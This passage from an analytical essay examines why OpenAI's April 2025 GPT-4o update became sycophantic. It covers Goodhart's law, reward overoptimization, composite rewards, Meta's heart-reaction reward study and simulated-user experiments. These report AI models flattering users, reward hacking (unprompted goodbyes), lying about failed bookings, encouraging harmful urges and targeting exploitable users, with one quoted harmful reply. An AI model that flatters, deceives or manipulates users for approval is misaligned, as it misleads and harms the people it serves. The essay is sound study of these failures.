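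The API tests date from early October 2025, more than five months after the rollback, so they did not cover HH and very probably did not cover GG. Some website replies graded as GPT-4o's may have come from a different model, because OpenAI had announced that it might pass sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to GPT-5 or a reasoning model. The researchers saw no indication that this happened through the API, so it could help explain why referrals to help were 40 times as high on the website as through the API.

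Model names can also mislead because a model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. The researchers compared their API results with tests from mid-August on the same openings. GPT-4o had barely changed, but GPT-5's bad behaviours outweighed its good ones roughly ten to one in August, and by October the good ones were well ahead. A published score for "GPT-4o" is therefore weak evidence about HH unless it is dated.

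One grader's notes also show that quick checks like CNN's can miss behavior that appears later in a conversation. In one conversation, GPT-4o tried to calm the user for about five turns and recommended professional help, then from around the seventh turn "started to escalate rapidly".

Broader comparisons suggest that sycophancy was also common in models trained without OpenAI's April changes. In May 2025, VentureBeat reported that the benchmark by Cheng and colleagues had found some sycophancy in every model tested (*After GPT-4o backlash researchers benchmark models on moral endorsement find sycophancy persists*). The article did not identify the version of GPT-4o. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared a large set of models by release date. All of them offered more considerations for the user's position than against it, and sycophancy had shown no significant upward trend since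 2024. About 65% were less sycophantic than the study's baseline, an average of GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, so OpenAI's models were somewhat more sycophantic than most, but not exceptionally so.

### What a rollback can identify

Complaints surged after OpenAI released HH, and the company reports more balanced responses after withdrawing it. This is decent evidence that something in the update mattered, but complaints are a crude measure because more people went looking for flattery once a few screenshots had spread. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* reproduces a comment from Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture, that the number of "universal theories of intelligence and consciousness" in his inbox rose at least tenfold when the update arrived. This observation depends less on such attention, though Leahy called it purely anecdotal.

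The rollback removed all of the update's changes together, so its effect cannot be divided among them. Suppose, as an invented example, that the earlier model flatters in 20% of test replies and the updated model in 50%, and that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, a memory change and fresher data. Any of the three changes could explain the rise, and comparing the two versions would not show which one did.

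| Flattering replies | Thumbs reward does everything | Each change adds 10 points | Rise needs all three changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GG | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| HH | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| HH without the thumbs reward | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| GG with only the thumbs reward added | 50% | 30% | 20% |

The rollback gives only the top two rows, which are the same under every explanation. Removing the thumbs reward from HH would show whether the effects of the three changes simply added up. It would not show whether the reward was enough on its own, because flattery falls to 20% both when the reward alone causes the whole rise and when the rise needs all three changes. OpenAI could tell those two cases apart only by adding the reward, and nothing else, to GG. If the reward is harmful by itself, OpenAI should be wary of it in every future model, but if the harm needs a particular combination, tests of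 individual changes will keep missing it.

The real comparison has more confounds than the invented one. OpenAI says that each update involves new post-training, so HH may not have been GG plus a few parts. Two training runs can also turn out differently by chance, and the public has seen only one run of each model. OpenAI changed the system prompt less than a day before it began the rollback. If it left the new prompt in place, users then had GG with firmer instructions against flattery, and part of any improvement came from those instructions.

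A comparison of two open models also measured a difference in sycophancy well but did not isolate its cause. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) examined the 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3, which share a base model but differ in their post-training. Sycophantic agreement was about ten times lower in Llama 3.3. Post-training can evidently change sycophancy a great deal, but the comparison does not show which part of it was responsible. In separate experiments for the same paper, the researchers trained two other models specifically against sycophancy and used sham training as a control. The rate fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral and from 52% to 28% in Gemma. These results are better evidence about cause because the researchers chose what to change and compared it with a control.

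GPT-4o was already sycophantic in GG, and the additional thumbs reward arrived only with HH, so OpenAI's explanation can account for at most the increase from GG to HH. The March emails also suggest that the problem began before HH. Brooks's conversation shows that it continued after HH, though that conversation may have involved a version later than GG.

This limit applies only to one reward, not to user approval in general. Earlier versions could have learned to flatter through some other use of thumbs ratings, or OpenAI could have favoured flattering versions when it chose which to release. They could also have learned this from paid annotators or from the example answers they were trained to imitate. Nothing OpenAI has published about GG distinguishes between these possibilities.

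## What theory predicts when user approval is added to a reward

Theory cannot establish which of these routes led to GPT-4o's sycophancy, but researchers have worked out when rewarding approval should make a model more sycophantic. The conditions are narrower than most retellings of Goodhart's law suggest. Under the same mathematics, sycophancy can rise after an update even when users do not reward it.

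### Four ways a measure can fail

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, in a remark about monetary policy, that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone relies on it "for control purposes". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that are now called Goodhart's law. A company that trains a chatbot on users' ratings could run into any of them.

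Regressional Goodhart comes from ordinary error in the measure. Suppose a thumbs-up depends partly on how good an answer is and partly on the user's mood. The top-rated answers will be good ones that also reached people in a good mood, so they are not as good as their ratings suggest. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the arithmetic for the simplest case, where quality and error are independent and both follow a bell curve. The real gain in quality is the apparent gain multiplied by quality's share of the total variance. If quality and mood vary equally, half of any improvement in ratings is real.

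Under those assumptions, optimizing harder for ratings wastes effort but still improves the answers. But according to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, higher scores go with lower values of the goal among the top-scoring cases. Ratings would have this problem if a few replies delighted people enormously for reasons unrelated to quality.

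Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization pushes the measure outside the range where anyone checked it. Among an older model's ordinary replies, slightly warmer feedback may be better because people take it in more readily. A reward model trained on those replies could learn that warmer is always better. Reinforcement learning would then produce replies warmer than any a rater had seen, such as one calling a joke product "absolutely brilliant". Gao and colleagues had seen a similar problem with length, when trained models wrote very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. A developer can correct for random error by discounting high scores, but extremal failures involve a sharp change in behaviour and are harder to anticipate.

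In causal Goodhart, the measure correlates with the goal for a reason that stops applying once someone intervenes. Suppose a chatbot tends to praise good drafts, and writers with good drafts tend to leave a thumbs-up. Praise then correlates with good writing in the data, but a model that learns to praise every draft doesn't make any of them better.

Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with aims of its own. Users who know that ratings shape the model could give a thumbs-up to every reply that favours their politics. The model could also be that party if it learned to manipulate people into rating it well, which is the danger Shear warned about. Gao and colleagues thought the models in their experiments were too weak for such strategies, and cautioned that their results might not hold for stronger ones. HH's flattery does not require such a strategy, because if flattering replies get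 better ratings, training makes them more likely whether or not the model represents the ratings.

These mechanisms often occur together. A rating error that depends on flattery is more dangerous than an equally large error that depends on the user's mood, because a model can do little about mood but can learn to flatter. Training can therefore produce the error that depends on flattery.

### Overoptimization curves

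Gao and colleagues made the standard measurement of what happens when training over-optimizes against a reward model. Human ratings would have cost too much to collect at every step, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 pairs of responses labelled by this "gold" model. They then optimized language models against the smaller reward models and tracked the gold model's scores.

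The small reward models' scores kept rising, while the gold scores rose at first and later fell. Gao and colleagues measured the distance *d* between a language model and its starting point as the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. In one method, they generated *n* responses and kept the one that the small reward model scored highest. The gold score then followed *d*(α − β*d*), where α and β are constants fitted for each reward model. That curve peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula after testing *n* up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for *n* up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the best fit was *d*(α − β log *d*).

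Larger reward models and more labels raised gold scores and reduced their decline. Larger language models reached their peak gold score at almost the same distance from the starting model as smaller ones. Penalizing that distance, a common safeguard, had much the same effect as stopping training early.

Those experiments used GPT-3 models. Researchers have since tried to reduce overoptimization by collecting new labels on the latest model's responses and retraining the reward model before each round. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested this over four rounds with small open models and a simulated rater. Overoptimization tended to shrink from round to round, and keeping all the earlier labels helped a great deal, but a little remained in every training setup tested.

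*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that the achievable improvement grows roughly with the square root of the smaller of two quantities, the KL divergence that the developer allows and the logarithm of the number of labelled comparisons. Experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model confirmed the result. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm, which raises the ceiling set by the labels by about 41%. Training past the point that the labels support adds risk without further improvement.

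By this reasoning, a company with a very large number of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can optimize further before its reward model stops predicting those ratings accurately. But the extra optimization improves whatever the ratings measure. If users reward flattery, more ratings make the reward model better at predicting which flattery they will rate highly.

Overoptimization also occurs without reinforcement learning. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reports it in methods that train directly on preferences and in methods that only select among finished responses. Optimizing a faulty measure can improve a model before harming it, or harm it from the start. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows both patterns in an artificial case with five possible responses. When the measure overrates two rare, bad responses, the true reward rises from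 0.31 to about 0.67 as optimization strengthens, then drops to 0.40. When the measure overrates a response that the model already gives half the time, the true reward falls from the start.

That second case may be closer to HH, because GPT-4o already flattered people before the April update. If the new reward overrated flattery, training on it may not have helped users even at first.

### Adding approval to other rewards

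OpenAI made thumbs ratings one part of a composite reward. Generally, no single model can maximize every reward at once, and *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) describes weighted sums like OpenAI's as the dominant workaround. The rewards in a sum may conflict, and the result is sensitive to the scale of each one.

The earlier business plan example shows that the result depends on how the scores are scaled. The candid reply led by 0.3 on quality and the gushing reply led by 0.5 on user approval, so the candid reply wins only if quality carries more than 62.5% of the weight. If a developer doubled the spread of the approval scores, that threshold would rise to about 77%.

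*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) is an early study of overoptimization in composite rewards. The researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue everyday dialogues. One reward measured how closely the model's wording matched the reply a person had given, and the other measured whether the model's reply had the same intent, such as informing or asking. They used an average of other text metrics as a stand-in for true quality. Optimizing either reward alone first raised this average and then lowered it, and they call the reward value at which the average peaked a proxy point. They estimated that the best pair of values for the two rewards differed from the two separate proxy points, and they attribute the difference to correlation between the rewards.

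A level of one reward that is safe alone may therefore be wrong in a mixture. Moskovitz and colleagues also point out that the best weights depend on how long training lasts, because each reward stops being a useful guide at a different point. To address this, they adjust the weights during training to keep each reward near its proxy point. The study used two automatic scores and no human ratings, so it cannot predict the size of any effect in ChatGPT. But it gives a reason to doubt OpenAI's practice of testing changes separately, since a reward that passed alone would need retesting in each new mixture.

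A new reward can also dominate an old one without anyone lowering the old one's weight. Many developers use an algorithm called GRPO, which generates a group of responses to the same prompt, adds up the rewards for each response and rescales the totals to a common spread. In work on image generators, *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) reports that the reward with the highest variance dominates this rescaling and makes the weights extremely hard to tune. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) found in *GDPO* that rescaling also loses information. For example, if two responses are scored on two pass-or-fail rewards and one response fails both, the other gets the same credit whether it passes one or both.

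Liu and colleagues also found that when one objective is much easier than the rest, the model often concentrates on it whatever the weights. This matches the RLHF Book lecturer's intuition about objectives that are easy to move. Putting more weight on the harder objective does not always help. Giving the easier reward only when a response had passed a threshold on the harder objective worked better.

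These findings suggest how the April changes could have weakened the primary reward signal's influence, as OpenAI says they did. Praise is easier to produce than sound criticism. If the thumbs scores also varied widely between responses while the primary signal's scores varied little, the new reward could have dominated even at a modest weight. This is only a possibility, because OpenAI has published neither its algorithm nor the spread of its scores. If this explanation is right, OpenAI could keep thumbs feedback but count it only for responses that already pass a test of accuracy or candour.

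### When training amplifies agreement

Unlike the work above, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, by Itai Shapira, Gerdus Benadè and Ariel Procaccia, deals specifically with sycophancy. It starts with a model that assigns a probability to each possible response, and a fixed reward for each response. Training increases reward, subject to a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The known optimal solution multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(β × reward), then rescales the results so that they add up to one. A higher β, the optimization pressure, shifts more probability to responses with high rewards.

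From this they derive an exact formula for the change in any behaviour. For agreement with false beliefs, the change equals the covariance between agreeing and the multiplier e^(β × reward), divided by the average multiplier, both computed over the starting model's responses. This covariance is positive, and training makes the model more sycophantic, exactly when agreeing responses receive larger multipliers on average than correcting ones. A similar formula covers systems that generate several responses and return the one with the highest reward.

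The change also scales with *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the starting model's rate of agreement. This product is 0.25 when the model agrees half the time and about 0.01 when it agrees 1% of the time. If a model almost never agrees with a false claim, training therefore has little agreement to amplify. That may help explain why HH became notorious for its replies about business ideas and life choices, where a model has no settled answer, rather than for arithmetic errors.

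Under light pressure, the change in sycophancy is approximately β × *p*(1 − *p*) × the agreement gap, which is the average reward for agreeing with a user's false belief minus the average reward for correcting it. The model becomes more sycophantic if the gap is positive and less sycophantic if it is negative.

Average rewards can mislead under heavy optimization, because the multiplier grows so fast with reward that a few responses with exceptional rewards outweigh the rest. In an invented example modelled on one by Shapira and colleagues, every agreeing response earns a reward of 1. Corrections usually earn 0, but one in ten is so well put that it earns 2. The agreement gap is 0.8, so light training makes the model agree more. Once β passes about 2.2, the rare excellent corrections outweigh the agreeing responses, and training pushes agreement below its starting level. Similarly, a few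 flattering replies with exceptional rewards can make heavy training increase agreement even when corrections earn more on average, so a developer who checks only average rewards could miss the danger.

### From ratings to a biased reward

Optimization can amplify a bias in the reward but cannot create one, so Shapira and colleagues looked for its source in the feedback. Developers often train reward models on pairs of responses using the Bradley–Terry model, which scores each response and converts the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers the higher-scoring one. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a difference of 1 gives about 73%. Only comparisons between an agreeing response and a correcting one can change how the two groups score relative to each other. If raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model and the data are unlimited, the agreement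 gap equals the average log-odds of raters choosing the agreeing response in these comparisons.

This average can be negative even when raters choose agreement in most comparisons. For example, if nine in ten agreeing responses beat a correction 60% of the time, and the remaining one in ten endorses something outrageous and wins only 1% of the time, raters choose agreement in 54% of comparisons. But the average log-odds are −0.09, because strong rejection of the few outrageous responses outweighs a mild preference for the rest. The learned reward therefore favours correction.

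Real preferences never fit the model exactly, but Shapira and colleagues prove that the agreement gap is still positive if the raters' bias exceeds a threshold that depends on the reward model's average error. They also construct an example with four responses in which raters favour agreement by this measure but the learned reward favours correction.

The formula for optimization applies to thumbs ratings because it holds for any reward, but the results about comparisons do not apply directly because thumbs ratings are not comparisons. If OpenAI's reward was the predicted chance of a thumbs-up, its agreement gap would be the average chance for agreeing responses minus the average chance for correcting ones. That chance cannot fall below zero, even for a reply that every user hated, so rare outrageous replies would do less to discourage agreement than they do with Bradley–Terry scores, which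 have no lower limit.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often rewards favour agreement in practice. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken guess, such as that muscle turns into fat without exercise. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Three public reward models then scored all 128. On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. The share was slightly larger when the user challenged an earlier answer by asking "Are you sure?"

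The researchers next checked whether these gaps predicted behaviour. They had a different model write several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of candidates grew, the selected response agreed with the user more often on prompts with a positive gap and less often on prompts with a negative gap. The model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before.

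The reward models scored correction above agreement on most prompts. It is therefore plausible that OpenAI's primary signal had limited sycophancy overall, with many exceptions. But the comparison has weaknesses. The researchers used different instructions to produce the agreeing and correcting responses and did not control for length or tone, so the scores may partly reflect an encouraging style. The reward models had between about 0.4 and 7 billion parameters and were trained on comparisons, not thumbs ratings. The questions tested factual agreement, not the praise and validation that caused most of the complaints about HH.

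Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favour agreement. A rater may like a supportive answer even without sharing the user's belief, or may share the user's mistake and prefer the answer that repeats it. Shared mistakes should be most common when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer. They therefore conjecture, but did not test, that training on such ratings produces more sycophantic rewards and models than training on independent raters' judgements. Every thumbs rating in ChatGPT comes from the user who is having the conversation, so the conjecture applies to the kind of data OpenAI turned into a reward in April.

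Their theory also suggests subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from raising agreement above its starting level. When every agreeing response earns one reward and every correcting response earns another, that penalty equals the agreement gap. OpenAI's separate sycophancy score for GPT-5 is the same general kind of remedy. Such a penalty needs a detector that reliably recognizes agreement, and a model trained hard against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit its mistakes.

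The formulas describe perfect optimization of a reward learned from unlimited data. Real reward models learn from limited data, and real training only approximates the best trade-off, so overoptimization of the kind Gao and colleagues measured could strengthen or reverse the predicted change. The theory can predict whether sycophancy will rise or fall only if the reward is known, and nobody outside OpenAI knows the rewards used for HH.

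### A worked example

A small calculation shows what the formula could mean for two successive releases. All of its numbers are invented. Assume that every agreeing response earns the same reward and that every correcting response earns the same reward. The formula then reduces to this:

new odds of agreeing = starting odds × e^(pressure × agreement gap)

The starting model agrees with 20% of users' false beliefs (odds of 0.25), and the pressure is 10. Each row of the table is a separate training run from that model.

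| Reward used in training | Agreement gap | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward | −0.5 | 0.2% |
| With one change worth +0.3 | −0.2 | 3.3% |
| With two such changes | +0.1 | 40% |
| Original reward diluted by half | −0.25 | 2.0% |

With either change alone, agreement stays far below 20%, and a test on 100 prompts would find about three failures. A reviewer might accept that if the change improved the model in other ways. With both changes, the gap becomes positive and the model agrees twice as often as it did before training. Each change adds 0.3 to the gap whether or not the other is present, but their effects on the percentage are very unequal because the formula multiplies odds.

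This is one way in which OpenAI's changes could each have looked good and still failed together. Tests of individual changes could still predict such a failure if they measured the agreement gap as well as the rate of sycophantic replies. The rate would be 3.3% after either change alone, so a developer who recorded nothing else might expect about 6% from the combination. But each change would also shift the agreement gap by 0.3, and the total of 0.6 exceeds the safety margin of 0.5, so a developer who measured the gap could predict the failure without training the combined model.

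The last row assumes that users' ratings are unbiased. The developer gives half the weight to the original reward and half to a new signal that scores agreement and correction equally. The gap shrinks from −0.5 to −0.25, and agreement rises to 2.0%. This is about twelve times the earlier release's rate (0.17% before rounding) but a tenth of the starting model's. Users would notice more flattery after the update, and a rollback would reverse the increase. A rise in sycophancy between releases therefore does not prove that users reward flattery.

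Dilution depends on how the developer combines the rewards. If OpenAI had added an indifferent signal without reducing or rescaling the old rewards, the gap would have stayed at −0.5 and agreement at 0.2%. In this simple model, an indifferent signal can bring a negative gap closer to zero but cannot make it positive, so it cannot raise agreement above the starting 20%. OpenAI could test whether dilution alone explains HH's sycophancy by comparing HH with the same model before reinforcement learning. If HH was more sycophantic than the earlier model, the loss of an old safeguard would not be enough to explain the increase, and some reward must have favoured agreement.

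### Approval and benefit

A reward signal could favour agreement for two reasons. The reward model may misjudge which replies users approve of, which is a technical error. Or users may really approve of replies that are bad for them, in which case the problem is the choice to measure approval rather than benefit.

Gao and colleagues measured only the technical error. Their gold model was correct by definition, so optimization could go wrong only through the mistakes of the smaller reward models. They acknowledged that human labels can also differ from what people want, citing a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball.

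More ratings, larger reward models and repeated retraining all improve predictions of user approval. They don't make approval a better indicator of what benefits users, and they could make matters worse by training the chatbot more accurately to win approval.

The April evidence suggests that the gap between approval and benefit was probably larger than the gap between reward and approval. Users in OpenAI's A/B test liked HH. If the reward model had badly misjudged users, HH would have scored well in training but disappointed them. Approval seems to have risen along with the reward, so most of the harm must have come from what users approved of.

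The test result is weaker evidence than it looks. OpenAI chose HH partly for that result, and the highest scorer in any group of candidates has probably been a little lucky, as regressional Goodhart predicts. More seriously, a short test in a small sample may not measure lasting approval, since people may enjoy lavish praise for a day and find it tiresome within a week. The complaints after the release fit this explanation, as does OpenAI's admission that it had focused too much on "short-term feedback". If the explanation is right, HH failed partly because users' early reactions differed from what they would approve of once they knew the model better.

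The complaints do not show whether users' approval of HH faded, because the people who complained may not have been the people who had liked it. If most users' approval fades, a longer trial or a request for ratings a week later would detect the next such update. But some users may keep approving of replies that harm them, as Brooks apparently did for three weeks with a later version of GPT-4o. A longer trial would only record more of their approval, so OpenAI would need a measure of benefit that does not depend on whether they like the replies.

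## Experiments that train models on user approval

Meta has published a comparison of versions of its chatbot that differ only in the weight of a reward for user approval. OpenAI has published no such comparison. Academic researchers have also trained small models on simulated approval, trained models to sound warm, and added a penalty for sycophancy to an existing reward. None of these experiments used the GPT-4o version that OpenAI rolled back, but they can show whether the proposed causes are strong enough to produce similar behaviour.

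### Meta's heart reactions

Users of Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, can press and hold a response to add a heart to it. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta turned those hearts into a reward, combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested the resulting models on real users.

Meta's users attached hearts to about 0.1% of messages, which is lower than the 0.6% of turns that users of the coding assistant Cider Chat rated. OpenAI gave no rate for ChatGPT in either of its posts on the April update. When reactions are this rare, most good answers get none, so a missing heart is weak evidence that a user disliked something. A few enthusiastic people can also have a large influence. If 2% of users react ten times as often as everyone else, they supply about 17% of all reactions. Hearts from Meta's users were concentrated in conversations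 involving emotional bonding with the chatbot, recommendations and personal writing, and people often used them to end a conversation warmly.

Meta chose hearts over thumbs ratings partly because hearts had the strongest positive link with whether new users came back. A rise of ten percentage points in hearts on a user's first day was associated with 8% higher odds of that user being active in the second week, compared with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up ratings and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down ratings. The analysis controlled for how heavily people used the chatbot on the first day, but people who already liked it were probably more likely both to leave hearts and to return. These figures therefore do not show that a chatbot trained to earn hearts would keep more users.

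Meta trained a language model with 8 billion parameters as the reward model, using a million responses, a tenth of which had hearts. It learned to predict the chance that a response would get a heart. On new data, it ranked a response with a heart above one without in about 85% of comparisons. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts in live trials.

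This reward model measured approval well but was much worse at measuring benefit. Han and colleagues found that it was poor at distinguishing factual responses from non-factual ones, and that it sometimes penalized appropriate refusals because people rarely react well to them. They concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone or style.

The researchers also checked whether ratings of single responses, such as thumbs, can teach a reward model to choose between two answers to the same prompt. They took a public set of paired comparisons, discarded one answer from each pair at random and labelled the other good or bad. A reward model trained on these single labels was only about 3% less accurate at picking the preferred answer than one trained on the full pairs, so the format of thumbs ratings is not a serious limitation. The labels came from annotators, though, so the test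 did not cover the biases of users who choose to rate responses.

### What more weight on hearts did

Meta then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. Each version wrote four responses to each prompt and learned from the one with the highest reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. The weights on helpfulness and safety were 0.7 and 0.3 in all three versions, and the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Meta assigned users to the three versions at random and collected at least a million prompts for each.

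| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Wrongful refusals on test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts were rare, so the large percentage rises amount to few extra hearts per prompt. Per million prompts, users gave about 1,000 hearts to the version with no weight on hearts, 1,097 to the middle version and 1,280 to the last. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller rise runs from under 1% to almost 19%. It is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent although one person may send many. The larger rise is far greater than chance would explain.

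Helpfulness fell even though its weight stayed the same, because its share of the total weight dropped from 70% to 64% and then to 54%. Han and colleagues explain that a model can only be optimized so much, so optimizing more for hearts leaves less for helpfulness and safety. OpenAI described the same kind of loss when it said that April's changes had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal. Meta's result is good evidence that adding an approval reward can weaken an existing reward's influence even if nobody reduces that reward's weight.

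Meta's experiment does not fully establish whether any drop in helpfulness came from diluting the helpfulness reward or from a direct conflict between hearts and helpfulness. Dilution is more likely, because Meta found that the two rewards generally rose and fell together. Training a fourth model with a neutral reward in place of hearts, at the same weight, would have tested this.

Helpfulness fell modestly. Meta reports drops of 4% and 16%, but these percentages mean little because the scores' zero point is arbitrary. If the scores follow the Bradley–Terry model, a drop of 0.25 means annotators would prefer the original version's reply in roughly 56% of comparisons. Safety violations rose by about 1.4 percentage points at the lower weight and no further at the higher one.

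The most visible change was in tone. Responses became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, but their length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship. This resembles the effusiveness that people noticed in HH, but Han and colleagues did not measure sycophancy, such as whether the new versions agreed with false beliefs, praised weak work or endorsed bad plans. In one of their examples, the preferred reply to a grateful user included a wish for a day "filled with joy, love, and positivity", which is gushing but harmless. The reward model's weakness on facts suggests that it would do little to discourage pleasant falsehoods, but it is unknown whether the trained models produced more of them.

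Meta found one clear case of reward hacking, in which a model earns reward through a trick that doesn't improve its answers. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, and the version trained with the highest weight on hearts began saying goodbye for no reason, with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" When one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye turn after turn. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. The goodbyes are an example of causal Goodhart, because people say goodbye and leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, but saying goodbye doesn't make a conversation pleasant.

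Meta saw visible hacking only at the weight of 0.3. But the version with a weight of 0.1 showed about 60% of the increase in goodbyes seen at 0.3, with about a third of the gain in hearts. The smaller weight reduced the side effects without removing them. This partly supports both sides of the dispute over whether OpenAI's mistake was how it balanced its rewards or that it rewarded approval at all. A company can limit the damage by choosing the weight carefully, as Meta did, but it first has to know which side effect to look for, and it would have been hard to predict that rewarding affection would make a chatbot end conversations early.

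Among published experiments, Meta's comes closest to an ablation of OpenAI's thumbs reward. It shows that a reward based on real users' reactions can change a chatbot's personality by itself, with no change to memory or training data. But hearts are only positive, so Meta's reward model learned to treat silence as the opposite of a heart, while OpenAI also had thumbs-down ratings. Meta also paired each reward with its own set of prompts, so its helpfulness reward may have had little chance to correct the replies that hearts encouraged. OpenAI has not said how it applied its rewards to different prompts.

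### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Five months before the April 2025 GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues warned in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) that training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could produce much worse behaviour than excessive cheerfulness. They trained a small chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in repeated rounds on ratings from simulated users.

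Each round began with conversations between the chatbot and another language model playing the user. The simulated user rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as having a thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as having a thumbs-down. They then trained the chatbot towards the thumbs-up replies and away from the thumbs-down ones, and started the next round with the updated chatbot. They used this indirect method because the simulated users were very bad at following instructions to give ratings only occasionally, as real people do.

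| Setting | Situation | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A user wants support for a harmful urge, such as gambling or theft | Encourage the user |
| Booking help | A booking fails, but the user cannot see the error | Claim success, or discourage the user from booking |
| Advice on actions | A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | Leave out the drawbacks |
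| Political questions | A user's question reveals their views | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The original chatbot already tended to agree with users about politics and sometimes gave poor advice, but otherwise behaved well. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem considered taking medication from work and selling it. The trained chatbot replied, "You're not stealing, you're just borrowing against your future winnings." Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in Google's Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

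In the therapy setting, the researchers also tested what happens when most users give sensible ratings. Only 2% of the simulated users rewarded encouragement of their harmful urges, yet the chatbot learned to encourage those users and give everyone else appropriate advice. These users' profiles described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, which made them easy to identify. But in a follow-up experiment where half the users were exploitable, the chatbot learned to distinguish them by favourite colour alone, encouraging people who liked red and not people who liked blue. When nothing in the opening message distinguished the two groups, the chatbot had to judge from the conversation, and it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of those with others.

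This experiment suggests how a thumbs reward and better memory could do more damage together than separately, since memory could help the model recognize the users who reward encouragement. But targeting such users cannot explain most of what people saw in April, because HH flattered many kinds of users, often in reply to a single message. Its behaviour was also obvious within days, whereas a model that flattered only 2% of its users might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

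Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards. In one, they mixed standard safety data into every round of training, but the harmful behaviour fell only a little even when this data made up three quarters of the total. In the other, GPT-4o-mini removed conversations it judged harmful before the chatbot could learn from them. This often helped. In the booking setting, however, the chatbot no longer lied about failed bookings but instead talked users out of booking, for example by questioning whether they wanted to travel in such bad weather. The filter caught the obvious lies but missed this subtler steering, which still earned good ratings.

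Standard tests often failed to reveal the change. The researchers ran two existing sycophancy tests, which check whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests one and whether its feedback on a piece of work depends on the user's opinion of it. Many of the harmful chatbots scored about the same as the original, and when only 2% of users were exploitable, there was no difference. Adding safety data improved the scores without making the therapy replies much safer. Adding a standard sycophancy test to OpenAI's release checks might therefore not have been enough. However, HH should have been easier to catch than a chatbot that targets a few users, because its flattery was widespread.

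### How much simulated users can show

The main weakness is that Williams and colleagues built much of the bias into their simulated users. In the therapy setting, those users wanted support for a harmful urge and gave high ratings when they got it. The experiment shows how training on such ratings affects a model, but not whether real people give them. The researchers acknowledge other artificial features: the booking tool always failed, and in the advice setting, users who took the harmful action had a good experience and gave higher ratings afterwards. They argue that the exact rates do not matter, because the 2% result requires only a small minority of real users to behave this way.

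That argument is reasonable, but the 2% result comes from one setting, where the approving minority was consistent in what it rewarded. Real users who like bad advice may differ in what they like and may rarely give feedback, which would make the pattern harder to learn. In three of the four settings, the chatbot and the simulated user also started as the same model, so the chatbot may have learned to exploit quirks that people do not share.

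The chatbot in these experiments also had no separate reward for accuracy or helpfulness. GPT-4o had several competing rewards, so the effect would probably be weaker even if ChatGPT's users were equally exploitable. The experiments show that thumbs ratings can be enough to cause severe sycophancy when the ratings are biased and little else in training counteracts them. They don't measure how strongly GPT-4o's other rewards counteracted flattery in April.

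The research that measured serious harm had no real users, and studies with real people fill part of that gap. Wen and colleagues, whose study Williams and colleagues cite, found at about the same time that training on human feedback can lead models to mislead the people judging their answers to factual and coding questions. Those judges were not ordinary users, and the stakes were low. Meta's later trial included many ordinary users but did not measure harmful agreement.

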